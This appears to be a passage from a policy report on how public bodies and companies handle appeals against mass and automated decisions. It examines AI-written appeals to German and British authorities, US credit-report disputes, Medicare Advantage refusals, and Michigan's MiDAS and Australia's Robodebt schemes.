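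Other newcomers have weak cases and little to lose by trying. The Gelsenkirchen court sees people copy stock arguments and accusations without fitting them to their case, and it warns that people without a lawyer often trust what the AI wrote. Weak claims are not new. In Saxony's three social courts, claimants withdrew 5,643 lawsuits in 2025, four times the 1,403 in which the authority gave in, according to Medienservice Sachsen. Some of those claimants may have run out of patience, but others probably learned too late that they had no case. Clearer reasons in the original decision and a quick preliminary review would help.

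Comparing extra successes with extra appeals gives a rough idea of which group is larger. Suppose appeals rise from 1,000 to 1,500 a year. If successes rise from 300 to 450, the newcomers win as often as the people who appealed before. If successes rise only to 330, just 6% of the newcomers won, though the overall overturn rate is still 22%. This assumes that the original decisions are no better or worse than before, and that reviewers haven't become stricter or more hurried. In Duisburg, a third of all lawsuits succeed at least in part, but the figures don't separate out the AI-written ones. Schmitz and colleagues know of no evidence that claimants' chances in the social courts have improved.

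Representatives judge weak cases differently from individuals because they can average their winnings over thousands of clients. A firm that keeps a quarter of each £200 payout would need a 20% chance of winning to break even on an appeal that costs £10 to prepare. If AI cut that cost to 10p, a 0.2% chance would be enough. Claims firms were filing templated demands over flight delays and injuries long before chatbots, and some now advertise AI for the same purpose. The natural remedy is to change how these firms get paid, as the Netherlands did for some property-tax objections.

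Hostile campaigns are the rarest of the four types in the dataset. The clearest examples, such as mass challenges to American voters' registrations, aren't appeals against decisions about the sender. The aim is to overwhelm an office or disrupt its work, so the merit of any single request hardly matters. Identity checks and limits on requests per person can help, but giving these senders better reasons for decisions would not.

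Even friendly campaigns can create a lot of work. RadicalxChange's *Building the canals before the flood* describes a go-kart track whose supporters used AI to help send 3,682 comments in a dispute over its lease. The operator boasted that the 345,000 words would take council staff 45 days to read. But the comments averaged only 94 words, about half a minute of reading each. If 45 days is roughly right, staff must spend most of that time logging and sorting, so grouping near-identical messages would save more time than shortening them.

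### Why a longer appeal can cost more than an extra one

The length of individual appeals can matter more than their number. Suppose a reviewer spends five minutes reading a two-page appeal and 55 minutes checking the file and deciding. An AI-written version runs to 40 pages and cites 12 rulings. At two minutes a page and ten minutes a ruling, reading it takes 80 minutes and checking the rulings takes two hours. With the same 55 minutes for the file and the decision, the review takes four and a quarter hours instead of one.

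An office that gets 50 short appeals on top of its usual 100 has 50 more hours of work. If it gets no extra appeals but 25 of the usual 100 become 40-page appeals, it has 81 more hours of work. A limit on appeals per person doesn't prevent this second increase. Real documents can be far longer than 40 pages. Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026) mentions claims of up to 300 pages in Saxony, and one German submission in the flooding dataset exceeded 4,000 pages. At two minutes a page, reading that submission alone would take more than three working weeks.

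Invented rulings take especially long to check. A reviewer usually finds a real ruling in the first search, but has to try other dates, courts and databases to be confident that one doesn't exist. An interviewee in The Irish Times' *Problem at work?* (2025) described employment filings whose legal references take hours to sort through, with dozens of letters arriving in some cases. The reviewer also can't dismiss an appeal just because it cites a fake ruling, since the woman with the stale debt might have included her proof of repayment on page 31.

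### Access to justice, or work shifted to public staff?

Campaigners say much of this demand was always legitimate. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) argues that governments have long used friction to ration services, since fewer people make a request that seems to need time or expertise. It warns against rebuilding that friction without thinking. Freedman (*Drowning in slop*, 2026) adds that many of these processes are deliberately hard to use, and fears that panicked governments will suppress demand in ways that hurt the people who most need help.

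Staff who receive the letters see the trend differently. In October 2026, *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI* (Lewis, 2026) reported that the Welsh council of Rhondda Cynon Taf had noticed more complaints about social services that were probably AI-written. In November, *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* (Thomas, 2026) described a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints at Newport council that was "only growing". British public bodies get no extra money for this work, according to TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer’*. In an interview with Rath (2026), *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*, the president of Germany's Federal Social Court warned that urgent cases could block the courts.

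These accounts are compatible, because a claimant with a good case can save an evening of writing and still give a judge four hours of reading. Part of the burden then falls on other claimants. NRV (2026), a German judges' association, points out that courts must examine AI-written arguments carefully, so people may wait longer for a decision. At Duisburg, judges closed 31% more urgent cases in 2025 than in 2024 but 11% fewer lawsuits. The loss of judges probably accounts for some of the fall in closed lawsuits, but courts also handle urgent cases first.

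*Justizministerkonferenz 2026* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that Germany's state justice ministers called for action in November 2026 and are considering a charge for urgent applications. The judges' association has suggested a simple digital route into the social courts, with help for users. If the courts used that route to ask each applicant for the decision, the alleged mistake and the proof, they could make the letters shorter without turning anyone away.

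## What did mass disputes do to the correction of credit reports?

Americans were filing large numbers of templated complaints about their credit reports before ChatGPT existed, so credit reporting has a longer record than Germany's social courts of how organisations respond to mass appeals. The record is also more informative, because the same three companies received similar complaints for years and treated them very differently from one year to the next.

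### How a dispute works

Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three big US credit bureaus, each keep files on more than 200 million people. About 15,000 lenders, debt collectors and other firms supply the data. Software turns each file into a credit score, which lenders use in wholly or partly automated decisions. A dispute usually contests an entry in the file, such as a missed payment or somebody else's debt, rather than the score itself. If the entry changes, so does the score.

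The Fair Credit Reporting Act governs the process, which the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2022) describes. (The CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency. "Bureaus" here always means the three companies.)

1. The consumer tells a bureau which entry is wrong and can attach proof.
2. The bureau must carry out a reasonable "reinvestigation", normally within 30 days. It gets up to 15 more if new evidence arrives.
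3. The bureau usually forwards the dispute to the firm that supplied the entry, through a shared system called e-OSCAR. The message contains a code for the type of dispute, some text and, since 2013, the consumer's documents.
4. The supplier checks its records and confirms the entry, corrects it or withdraws it.
5. The bureau updates the file and tells the consumer the result. It must delete or correct an entry that nobody can verify.

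A bureau may refuse to investigate a dispute that it reasonably considers frivolous or irrelevant, but it has to tell the consumer so.

This process can fail in two directions. In step 4, the firm that may have made the mistake checks its own work. If a lender's database wrongly lists a debt as unpaid, an employee who looks at the same database will confirm the error, even if the consumer attached a receipt. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, says a bureau that defers to suppliers is like "a judge who always rules for the defendant".

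The deletion rule in step 5 can produce the opposite mistake, because a genuine default disappears from the file if the lender doesn't verify it. Credit-repair firms charge people to dispute negative entries, and some promise to remove accurate ones. The CFPB's 2022 report cites an estimate of up to 46,000 such businesses, nearly all run by one person, and warns that many charge illegal fees or mislead their customers. When they get a true default removed, the next lender can't see the risk it is taking, which is the harm *H* from reversing a correct decision.

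### Why the complaint totals differ

A consumer who can't resolve a dispute with a credit bureau can complain to the CFPB. The CFPB forwards the complaint to the company, which has up to 60 days to give a final answer. The CFPB doesn't rule on who is right, so in practice the complaint is a second appeal to the same company, with a regulator watching. There are far more disputes than complaints, but most of the public figures are about complaints.

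| Year | All complaints to the CFPB | About credit or consumer reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 | more than 150,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 | 1.3 million |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 | 2.7 million |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 | 5.8 million |

The totals for all complaints come from the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Other documents give different figures for 2025, mostly because they count different things. Of the 5.8 million complaints about credit or consumer reporting, 5.1 million were about the three big bureaus, and the rest were about lenders, tenant-screening companies and others. The CFPB sent 5.3 million of the 5.8 million to companies. The National Consumer Law Center counted just under 5 million in the CFPB's public database, which leaves out complaints that companies return as fraudulent or sent by an unauthorised third party. The totals also exclude about 302,000 complaints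 of all kinds that companies returned as duplicates.

The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) gives two figures for January 2024 to June 2025 that are harder to reconcile: 3.9 million complaints about the three bureaus and 4.6 million complaints sent to them.

These totals are of complaints, not people. A consumer can complain about up to four companies in one session, and in 2020 the average person who complained about credit reporting filed 3.4 complaints. At that rate, the 5.8 million complaints in 2025 came from about 1.7 million people.

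### Credit-repair firms or real errors?

The industry blames credit-repair firms, templates and bots. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, says 95 to 98% of complaints come from credit-repair organisations. A study that the bureaus commissioned in 2021 found shared wording in nearly half of complaints and treated this as a sign of credit repair. The National Consumer Law Center replies that companies flagged only about 3% of credit-reporting complaints in 2024 as possibly coming from an unauthorised third party.

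The 95% figure is hard to reconcile with what companies told the CFPB. In 2025 they returned about 63,000 complaints because of an unauthorised third party and 470,000 because they suspected the consumer of fraud. Together these made up 9% of the complaints they received. One bureau made more than 90% of the returns for suspected fraud, although many people send the same complaint to all three bureaus.

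But 3% is probably too low, because companies see only the complaints that the CFPB passes on. In the year to September 2022 the CFPB received nearly a million credit-reporting complaints and sent companies about 565,000. It held back most of the rest because it suspected a hidden third party, according to its *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2023). Nobody has a good measure of the true share. The share is also a poor guide to how many complaints have merit, since both credit-repair firms and consumers can file valid or hopeless ones. The law lets representatives complain for a consumer if they have permission and say who they are.

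The consumer groups' explanation is that credit reports are full of mistakes. The best-known evidence is a 2012 study by the Federal Trade Commission, another consumer-protection agency. According to the National Consumer Law Center's summary, one consumer in five had a verified error in a credit report, and one in 20 had an error serious enough to lead to a refusal or a higher price. Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, found similar rates in 2021 and 2024. Typical errors include files that mix up two people, debts that a court has thrown out, and records that list living people as dead.

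An error rate of one in five among 200 million people would mean that 40 million have errors in their credit reports. The estimated 1.7 million people who complained in 2025 are about 4% of that number, so real errors could account for every complaint. But the people who complained are not necessarily the ones with errors. And if the error rate has stayed at roughly one in five, it can't explain why complaints about credit reporting grew 37-fold between 2019 and 2025.

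The growth must come mainly from changes in how readily people complain. The CFPB cites credit-repair firms, advice from social media influencers, AI tools, and people filing more complaints per session or returning to file again. AI can't have started the growth, because total complaints had already nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021. It could well have contributed to the two doublings since 2023, but the CFPB has published no count of AI-written complaints.

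Poor investigations also contribute to the growth in disputes, since people whose valid complaints go nowhere have a reason to send another. In January 2025 Equifax agreed to pay $15 million to settle findings by the CFPB. The findings, as summarised by the law firm Goodwin, included "excessive deference" to the firms that supply data and letting deleted errors back into files. In a pending case, the CFPB alleges that Experian failed more than 2 million times to tell suppliers about disputed information. Experian denies the allegations and says it investigates every dispute thoroughly.

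It is hard to see how the credit bureaus could have investigated disputes thoroughly with the staff they had. From 2019 to 2021, as complaints were tripling, Equifax cut the staff who handled complaints and disputes from 1,300 to 1,040, and TransUnion cut its staff from 255 to 171, while Experian increased its staff from 550 to 730. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reports that TransUnion's 171 workers dealt with disputes over 38 million entries in 2021. If each worked 1,600 hours, that allowed about 26 seconds per entry. Software must have handled most of them without meaningful human review. TransUnion says it has since added staff but won't say how many.

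### Relief followed the regulator

When a bureau changes a consumer's file in response to a complaint, the CFPB counts this as "relief". The share of complaints that end in relief is roughly an overturn rate, and it has fluctuated widely.

| Period | Share of complaints that led to relief | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | nearly 25% across the three bureaus | Far fewer complaints |
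| 2021 | under 2% across the three | Bureaus rejected suspected third-party complaints in bulk |
| 2022 | TransUnion: over half; Experian: nearly half; Equifax: probably similar | The CFPB had publicly accused the bureaus of breaking the law |
| 2024 | Experian: nearly 20% | Complaints doubled |
| 2025 | Experian: under 1%; TransUnion: roughly half its earlier rate by October; Equifax: no similar fall | The CFPB cut back enforcement; Equifax was under a binding order |

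The accuracy of credit files can't have changed this much in six years. A change in who complains could explain some of the movement, for instance if credit-repair firms sent many hopeless cases in 2021. But it doesn't explain why the rate recovered in 2022 while volumes stayed high, or why the three bureaus diverged in 2025. ProPublica, whose analysis supplies the figures for 2024 and 2025, points out that the rates at TransUnion and Experian fell while the Trump administration was dismantling the CFPB. Equifax had signed its settlement days before the change of government and remained bound by it.

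Part of the fall has innocent explanations. TransUnion told ProPublica that it now sends third-party complaints with too little documentation to another internal channel, where some may succeed without showing up in the data. The bureaus also use the word "relief" differently. In 2022 Equifax reported almost none, although many of its letters told people that it had removed or updated an entry.

For a comparison from July 2022, the CFPB selected about 8,500 cases in which a consumer had sent the same text and attachments to all three bureaus on the same day. TransUnion reported relief in 45% of them and Experian in 29%, while the wording of Equifax's letters suggested a change in 51%. Some of the gap may exist because an entry can appear in one bureau's file and not another's, but a consumer's chances clearly depended on the reviewer as well as the strength of the case.

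The CFPB, under its current leadership, cites a more favourable figure: complaints that ended in a corrected file rose from 1.3 million in 2024 to 2.1 million in 2025. But complaints about the three bureaus rose from about 2.5 million to 5.1 million, so the share that brought relief fell from roughly 52% to 41%. An increase of 0.8 million corrections against 2.6 million more complaints suggests that about 31% of the additional complaints led to a change. This estimate is rough because the definitions differ, and Experian's near-total stop lowers it. Still, if almost all the additional complaints were bogus, the bureaus changed a large number of files for no reason.

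Credit bureaus may have changed some entries for bad reasons. A dispute counts as ending in relief if the entry changed, even if nobody established that the entry was wrong. A bureau might delete an accurate record of a default because the lender missed the deadline. Separating corrected errors from mistaken deletions would require auditing a random sample of both changed and unchanged entries against the lenders' original records.

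### What happens to a valid dispute that looks like a template?

In 2020 and 2021 the bureaus often used a complaint's wording to decide whether to answer it. In one standard rejection, they said that the complaint met the criteria for a credit-repair organisation, partly because its text resembled "20+ other complaints within a 45-day period". The consumer then did not find out whether the entry was correct.

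Under this rule, the bureaus' screens rejected complaints that used the sample letters the CFPB and the Federal Trade Commission publish for disputing an error. Unrelated complaints could also match, because there are few ways to write "this account isn't mine". If the rule still applied in 2025, when each bureau received about 210,000 complaints every 45 days, any wording that one complainant in 10,000 used would trigger it.

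When the bureaus relaxed their screens in 2022, the CFPB could test whether the strict screens had been filtering out weak complaints. If they had, the complaints that passed them should have succeeded more often than those that came through later. The CFPB compared only complaints that received an individual reply, and only replies from employees who had worked in both periods. The share of these complaints that led to relief instead rose from 14% under the strict screens to more than 56% afterwards.

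The CFPB concluded that the screens had rejected complaints that would probably have succeeded. The comparison doesn't quite prove this. The same employees may have received new instructions, because by then the CFPB had publicly accused the bureaus of ignoring their legal duties. The bureaus had also announced in March 2022 that they would stop listing many medical debts, which gave staff more entries to delete. Some of the jump therefore reflects more generous reviewers (a higher *s*, and perhaps a higher *f*) rather than better complaints. Still, the bureaus had claimed that the rejected complaints lacked merit, and once they started answering most complaints, they changed the file in nearly half of all cases.

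AI makes similar wording an even worse test. Thousands of people who ask the same chatbot the same question will get similar letters, while a credit-repair firm that wants to avoid detection can tell the chatbot to phrase every letter differently. The test then stops honest people and lets deliberate mass filers through. Goodwin notes that the CFPB raised the problem of ChatGPT-written complaints in its 2023 report, when the technology was only weeks old.

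Credit bureaus can also reject a well-documented dispute because they doubt that the consumer sent it. ProPublica reported on Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant whose file listed a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. Her score fell by about 85 points. She disputed the entry twice and then complained to the CFPB, and all three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt. In December 2025 she sent another dispute by certified mail, with a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she didn't owe the money. TransUnion replied by postcard that it believed the request hadn't come from her. She sued all three bureaus the next month.

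A bureau that suspected an impostor could have asked Sheppard to confirm her identity and then read the letter. That would have cost a little more than a postcard but far less than a lawsuit. Similar wording could also be a reason to group complaints or contact the people named in them, but it doesn't show whether a particular debt is theirs.

### The CFPB's changes in 2026

The CFPB tightened its complaint process. On 27 January 2026 the Consumer Data Industry Association, the credit bureaus' trade group, asked the CFPB to tell people at the outset that they must go to a credit bureau first. About a week later the CFPB added three pages of notices to its complaint form. National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* reports that consumers must now dispute an error with the credit bureau first, wait 45 days before complaining to the CFPB, and attest that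 what they write is true.

Orrick's *CFPB announces changes to address ‘flaws’ in consumer complaint system* (2026) summarises later changes. People who create an online account must now verify an email address and a mobile number, and third parties must disclose their role. In June the CFPB was still planning to check postal addresses. It was also considering new ways for bureaus to send back complaints, for example when the consumer hasn't disputed the entry first or seems to be abusing the process.

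The CFPB's three main reasons are that mass filers slow down the handling of genuine complaints, that credit-repair firms use complaints to get around the dispute process Congress designed, and that unreliable complaints make the data useless for spotting real problems in the market. The first is a fair description of flooding. The second depends on how many people skip the dispute stage, and the evidence on that conflicts badly.

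According to CFPB figures up to mid-2025, about 90% of consumers who complain of an inaccurate entry or a poor investigation say they have already disputed it. Equifax's records confirm this for only about 37% of them and TransUnion's for about 30%, while Experian's figure has matched or exceeded the consumers' own since 2024. Consumers have a reason to exaggerate, but that can't explain why the bureaus' figures differ so much. If a bureau could return every complaint for which it found no earlier dispute, a consumer's access to the complaint system would depend largely on that bureau's record-keeping. Such a rule would turn away about 70% of these complaints based on TransUnion's records, compared with about 10% based on what consumers report.

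The National Consumer Law Center argues that the notices misstate the law, because the act that created the complaint system doesn't require anyone to go to a bureau first. It also points out that many complaints don't involve anything to dispute. In 2024, 30% of credit-reporting complaints were about improper use of a report, such as a company looking at a file without permission. In 2025, nearly 16,000 complaints were about trouble filing a dispute or getting information about one by phone, and some of those people can't do what the notices require. The group estimates that reading the three pages would take consumers 300,000 hours a year. That estimate is probably too high, because it counts every complaint separately and one session can produce several.

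Its objections to the trade group's other requests are stronger. A cap on complaints per phone number would hit families that share a phone, and a victim of identity theft may need to complain about dozens of firms. A cap per internet address would hit people who use a library computer or get help from a legal-aid office. The CFPB's announced changes include neither cap. (Whether identity checks stop abuse in general is a separate matter, as is charging representatives a fee.)

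It isn't yet clear whether the changes have reduced the number of complaints or which complaints they deter. The CFPB's latest annual report stops at the end of 2025. A lower total alone wouldn't show whether the notices had deterred credit-repair firms or people like Sheppard. A useful test would compare relief rates before and after the changes at a bureau whose policies had stayed constant. If the changes had deterred mostly weak complaints, the rate should rise.

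Outsiders are losing the means to check complaints. Berry (2026), in *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*, reported in August that the agency will stop publishing consumers' written accounts, which it considers one-sided. Without them, researchers can't see how many new complaints share a template or whether a rejected complaint contained a specific, checkable claim. The agency will also stop publishing charts of the data, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*. The CFPB also has fewer staff to check complaints itself. In December 2026, the Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* found that the agency's staff had shrunk by almost 40% since January 2025 and that it had started one enforcement case under its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year in the past.

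## Why do so many wrongly refused people never appeal?

Credit bureaus receive millions of disputes, but in many other systems most people don't contest a decision against them. Some of the best figures come from Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public health insurance for older and disabled people. Its insurers require prior authorisation for many expensive treatments, meaning they must approve a treatment before the patient gets it.

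### Medicare Advantage: one refusal in nine

Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and refused 4.1 million wholly or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers reversed 80.7% of the refusals they contested at least in part. That makes roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 full or partial reversals, and leaves more than 3.6 million refusals that nobody contested.

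For 2025, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a lower overturn rate of 67%. The rate may not actually have fallen, because the new figure covers only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers. The rules also let insurers publish percentages without the number of appeals used to calculate them.

Software makes only part of these decisions. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) reports that in a survey of 93 insurers, 84% of those that responded used AI or machine learning for some task. But a health professional must review any Medicare Advantage refusal based on medical necessity. Some patients say this review doesn't happen. *AI-Generated Denials* (2026) describes a Minnesota lawsuit alleging that UnitedHealth Group uses AI "in place of real medical professionals". The courts had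 not decided these cases by May 2026, so the appeal figures are best read as evidence about human decisions made with software's help.

People who appeal aren't a random sample, so the 80.7% reversal rate may not hold for uncontested refusals. If it did, another 2.9 million refusals would be wrong. If every reversal corrected a mistake, and wrongly refused patients were ten times as likely to appeal as rightly refused ones, about 830,000 of the uncontested refusals, or 23%, would be wrong. The factor of ten is a guess, and nobody knows the real number.

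A reversal doesn't always mean that the refusal was a mistake. A doctor may have left a document out of the original request and then sent it with the appeal. Insurers may also give in for tactical reasons. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's public quality rating. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) points out that an insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to concede the ones it gets.

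The same analysis draws on two reports by the US health department's inspector general and breaks the figures down by type of post-hospital care. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Type of care | Average Medicare payment per stay | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | $43,000 | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | $24,000 | 31% | 43% | 13% |
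| Skilled nursing facility | $16,000 | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Appeals are more common when more money is at stake, but less likely to succeed. Patients refused a nursing facility were the least likely to appeal, though nearly all who did won. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* concludes that some patients were refused necessary care and raises concerns about refusals that nobody appealed. One contractor, UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, handled half of the nursing facility requests, and insurers reversed 97% of its refusals that were appealed.

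A random audit could replace these guesses. If independent doctors reviewed 400 randomly chosen uncontested refusals, they could estimate the share that were wrong to within about five percentage points.

### Michigan's MiDAS: checking the cases nobody appealed

Michigan officials did look at the uncontested cases, but only after a lawsuit. From October 2013, the state used software called MiDAS to find fraud in unemployment claims. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how MiDAS compared people's claims with the wages their employers reported each quarter. If an employer didn't break the wages down by week, the software spread them evenly over all 13 weeks. A man who earned $6,500 in five weeks and then lost his job would seem to have earned $500 a week while claiming benefits.

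MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire about why they had felt entitled to benefits. One of the options was "I needed the money". The software treated anyone who chose that answer as a fraudster, even if they also said they hadn't given false information on purpose. It did the same to anyone who didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post.

Many people never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS searched up to six years back, so it often accused people who had long since stopped claiming. It posted the questions to their old online accounts and sent an email that didn't mention fraud. Letters went to the last known address, and when the post office returned them, MiDAS kept using the same address. Claimants had 30 days to appeal after a fraud finding. The state could then take tax refunds and wages to recover the money, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount and interest of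 1% a month.

People can't weigh their chances against the burden of appealing if they don't know about the decision. One claimant, Teddy Broe, didn't see the notices because he had stopped checking his account once his benefits ended, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). When he did write to appeal, the agency at first rejected his letter as too late.

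In 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished reviewing 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

| How the agency had decided | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| **Both** | **62,784** | **about 70%** |

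Only 4,955 other cases had gone through appeals, about 7% of the total. So in this system most of the people who never appealed had a good case. Human involvement roughly halved the rate of false accusations but left it very high. One likely reason is that staff could decide cases using the same decision trees as the software. (How many cases were fully automated is disputed. The agency had earlier put the share at about 15% under the definition used in the lawsuit, far below the 64% in the table.)

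People often quote a higher error rate of 93%. That figure comes from an earlier stage, when the state had reviewed 22,427 cases (Associated Press, 2017). A reversed fraud finding also didn't always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most of the reversals, people had received too much but hadn't meant to cheat.

Individual appeals did little to end the practice. Claimants sued in April 2015, and the agency switched off automatic fraud findings that August. In November the US Department of Labor found that Michigan had broken federal law, and a 2017 settlement led to the review of old cases. The agency said it was refunding $20.8 million. A separate lawsuit for damages produced another $20 million after nearly nine years, according to the University of Michigan (2024). To be sure of a share, people had to return a signed form by a deadline, according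 to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Deadline is Monday to return forms in lawsuit against UIA* (2024). People who had not read the agency's original letters therefore had to read a new one to be sure of payment.

### Who appeals

Even when the letter arrives, some people are much more likely to act on it than others. In a 2024 survey by the Commonwealth Fund, an American health foundation, fewer than half of insured adults who thought they had received a wrong medical bill challenged it. The most common reason for not challenging a bill was not knowing they could, especially among younger and poorer people. KFF's analysis of 2022 data, republished by CSG Actuarial, suggests that Medicare Advantage patients may also be unaware of their rights or find the process intimidating. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* says that many patients can't understand the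 letter that explains what the insurer will pay.

Education seems to matter in a similar way. In *Paths to Justice* (1999), a large survey of legal problems in England and Wales, Hazel Genn found that people who did nothing about a problem tended to have lower incomes and fewer qualifications. The survey covered disputes of all kinds, most of them unrelated to software.

Property tax is closer to automated decisions, because American assessors use statistical models to value most homes. In *The Assessment Gap*, Avenancio-León and Howard (2022) found that Black and Hispanic homeowners in the county that includes Chicago were less likely to appeal and less likely to win if they did, and that they got smaller reductions when they won. A system that corrects only the valuations people contest can therefore make the tax less fair, even if each correction is right.

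People in poor health have more reason to appeal but less energy to do it. The nursing-care figures suggest that the appeal rate depends heavily on who does the paperwork. A hospital or clinic can appeal for a patient, and it has more reason to do so for a $43,000 stay than for a $16,000 one. That would explain why the appeal rate rises with the payment, though differences between the patients may also contribute.

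Help matters at the hearing as well. In a 1989 study of British tribunals, Hazel Genn and Yvette Genn estimated that a skilled representative raised a claimant's chance of winning a social security appeal from 30% to 48%. Human officials had made the decisions under appeal. The estimate may be too high because advisers prefer strong cases, which is hard to correct for fully, but even a smaller effect would matter to somebody deciding whether to appeal.

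### What an extra stage does to appeal numbers

In 2013 the UK began requiring benefit claimants to ask the Department for Work and Pensions to reconsider a decision before they go to a tribunal, a step called mandatory reconsideration. Officials make most of these decisions, but many decision-makers use the same two-stage design for automated ones.

Social security tribunals received about half a million cases in the year before the change and little more than 100,000 two years later. Reconsideration was one cause of the fall. Another was that the department had cut back on repeat medical assessments, so there were fewer decisions to contest. The figures don't show how many of the people who no longer appealed had got what they wanted and how many had given up.

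The success rates give some reason to worry. In the late 2010s, reconsideration changed about one in five decisions on Personal Independence Payment, the main disability benefit, while the tribunal found for about seven in ten of the claimants who reached it. A 2017 freedom-of-information request also revealed that the department had an internal target to uphold 80% of its original decisions at reconsideration. A target like that makes it hard for reviewers to exercise real authority.

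Suppose that 400 wrongly refused people are willing to appeal. If they go straight to a tribunal that corrects 75% of wrong decisions, 300 of them win. If they must first go through an internal review that corrects 25%, the review settles 100 cases cheaply. If half of the other 300 people then carry on, the tribunal corrects another 112. The tribunal hears 250 fewer cases, but 88 fewer people get the right decision. To avoid that loss, almost nine in ten of the people who lost the internal review would have to carry on. If the review corrected 60% of the errors, only half would have to carry on.

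An appeals system can keep its cheap first stage and lose fewer people by automatically sending every upheld refusal to the outside reviewer, as Medicare Advantage does. Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and plans sold on the federal marketplace don't have this rule. Their overturn rates in 2025 were 47% and 43%, compared with 67% for Medicare Advantage. The inspector general has suggested that insurers are more careful when reviewing refusals they know an outsider will check. The patients and treatments also differ, so the rule may explain only part of the gap.

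### Robodebt: winning an appeal without changing the system

Australia's Robodebt scheme made almost the same mistake as Michigan's on a larger scale. From 2015 the government compared the income that benefit recipients had reported to Centrelink, its payments agency, with their yearly income in tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records didn't show when people had earned the money. If a recipient didn't supply the missing details, the software divided the year's income by 26.

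A student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no income while claiming. Averaging spreads her earnings evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 each time she claimed, and the software calculates a debt. The method works only for people whose income is steady all year, who are the least likely to need benefits for part of it.

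Officials had previously done much of the checking of such mismatches, for example by asking employers for pay records. Robodebt shifted that work to recipients, who had to find payslips that might be several years old. If they couldn't, Centrelink used the averaged figure. In effect, recipients had to prove that they owed nothing, although the law required the government to prove that they owed something. Shifting the work saved Centrelink a lot of staff time, which was the scheme's main attraction.

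People who appealed could win. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that an averaged income didn't prove a debt, and he made several similar rulings that year. The government did not challenge them at the tribunal's higher level, where a decision would have been public. Lower-level rulings were not published, so Centrelink could correct the one debt and keep using the same method on everyone else. The government did not renew Carney's appointment when it ended later in 2017.

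The same thing happened at first in court. When one woman brought a test case in 2019, Centrelink recalculated her debt as zero, which left little for the judge to decide. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, continued her case, and in November 2019, 32 months after Carney's first ruling, the government conceded that her debt had no lawful basis. When the Federal Court approved a class settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people.

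An appeal that exposes a widespread fault helps other people only if somebody applies the lesson to their cases. Robodebt's managers had a financial reason not to, and conceding the occasional appeal let them continue the scheme at little cost. Medicare Advantage insurers may have a similar reason to give in when a patient appeals and keep refusing the patients who don't.

### Correcting a whole group at once

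If all 433,000 of those people had appealed and each review had taken two hours, a single reviewer would have needed about 540 years. Every review would have dealt with the same question. A database search for all the debts based on averaging could have taken an afternoon, or a few weeks if the records were messy. In 2020 the government promised to refund these debts without waiting for people to apply.

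Group correction of this kind works best when the fault shows up in the records. Michigan's reviewers overturned every fraud finding that rested only on a failure to reply. They also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures. By May 2017, averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals in cases where staff had been involved, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Another 15% depended on new information from the claimant that was not in the agency's files, so those cases still needed individual review.

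Everyone in the group must also have the same problem. The federal court in Michigan refused to let one lawsuit cover everyone accused by MiDAS, because some had received confusing notices, some had received none, and the wages of only some had been averaged. An agency can avoid this difficulty by sorting cases by what went wrong, but motivating it to do so is harder. A law could require the agency either to appeal publicly against a ruling that finds a general fault or to apply that ruling to all similar cases. This would have closed the loophole that Centrelink used.

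Suspending a decision during an appeal protects people while they wait. Grant Bauserman, the named plaintiff in the Michigan damages case, appealed on time against a demand for $19,910. The agency took his tax refund anyway, three months before it admitted that he owed nothing. In the UK, people refused one sickness benefit could receive payments during a tribunal appeal but not during mandatory reconsideration. In 2020 the High Court ruled that making them go through reconsideration first was unlawful. But suspension doesn't help people who never appeal unless the agency stops acting on all decisions of the suspect type.

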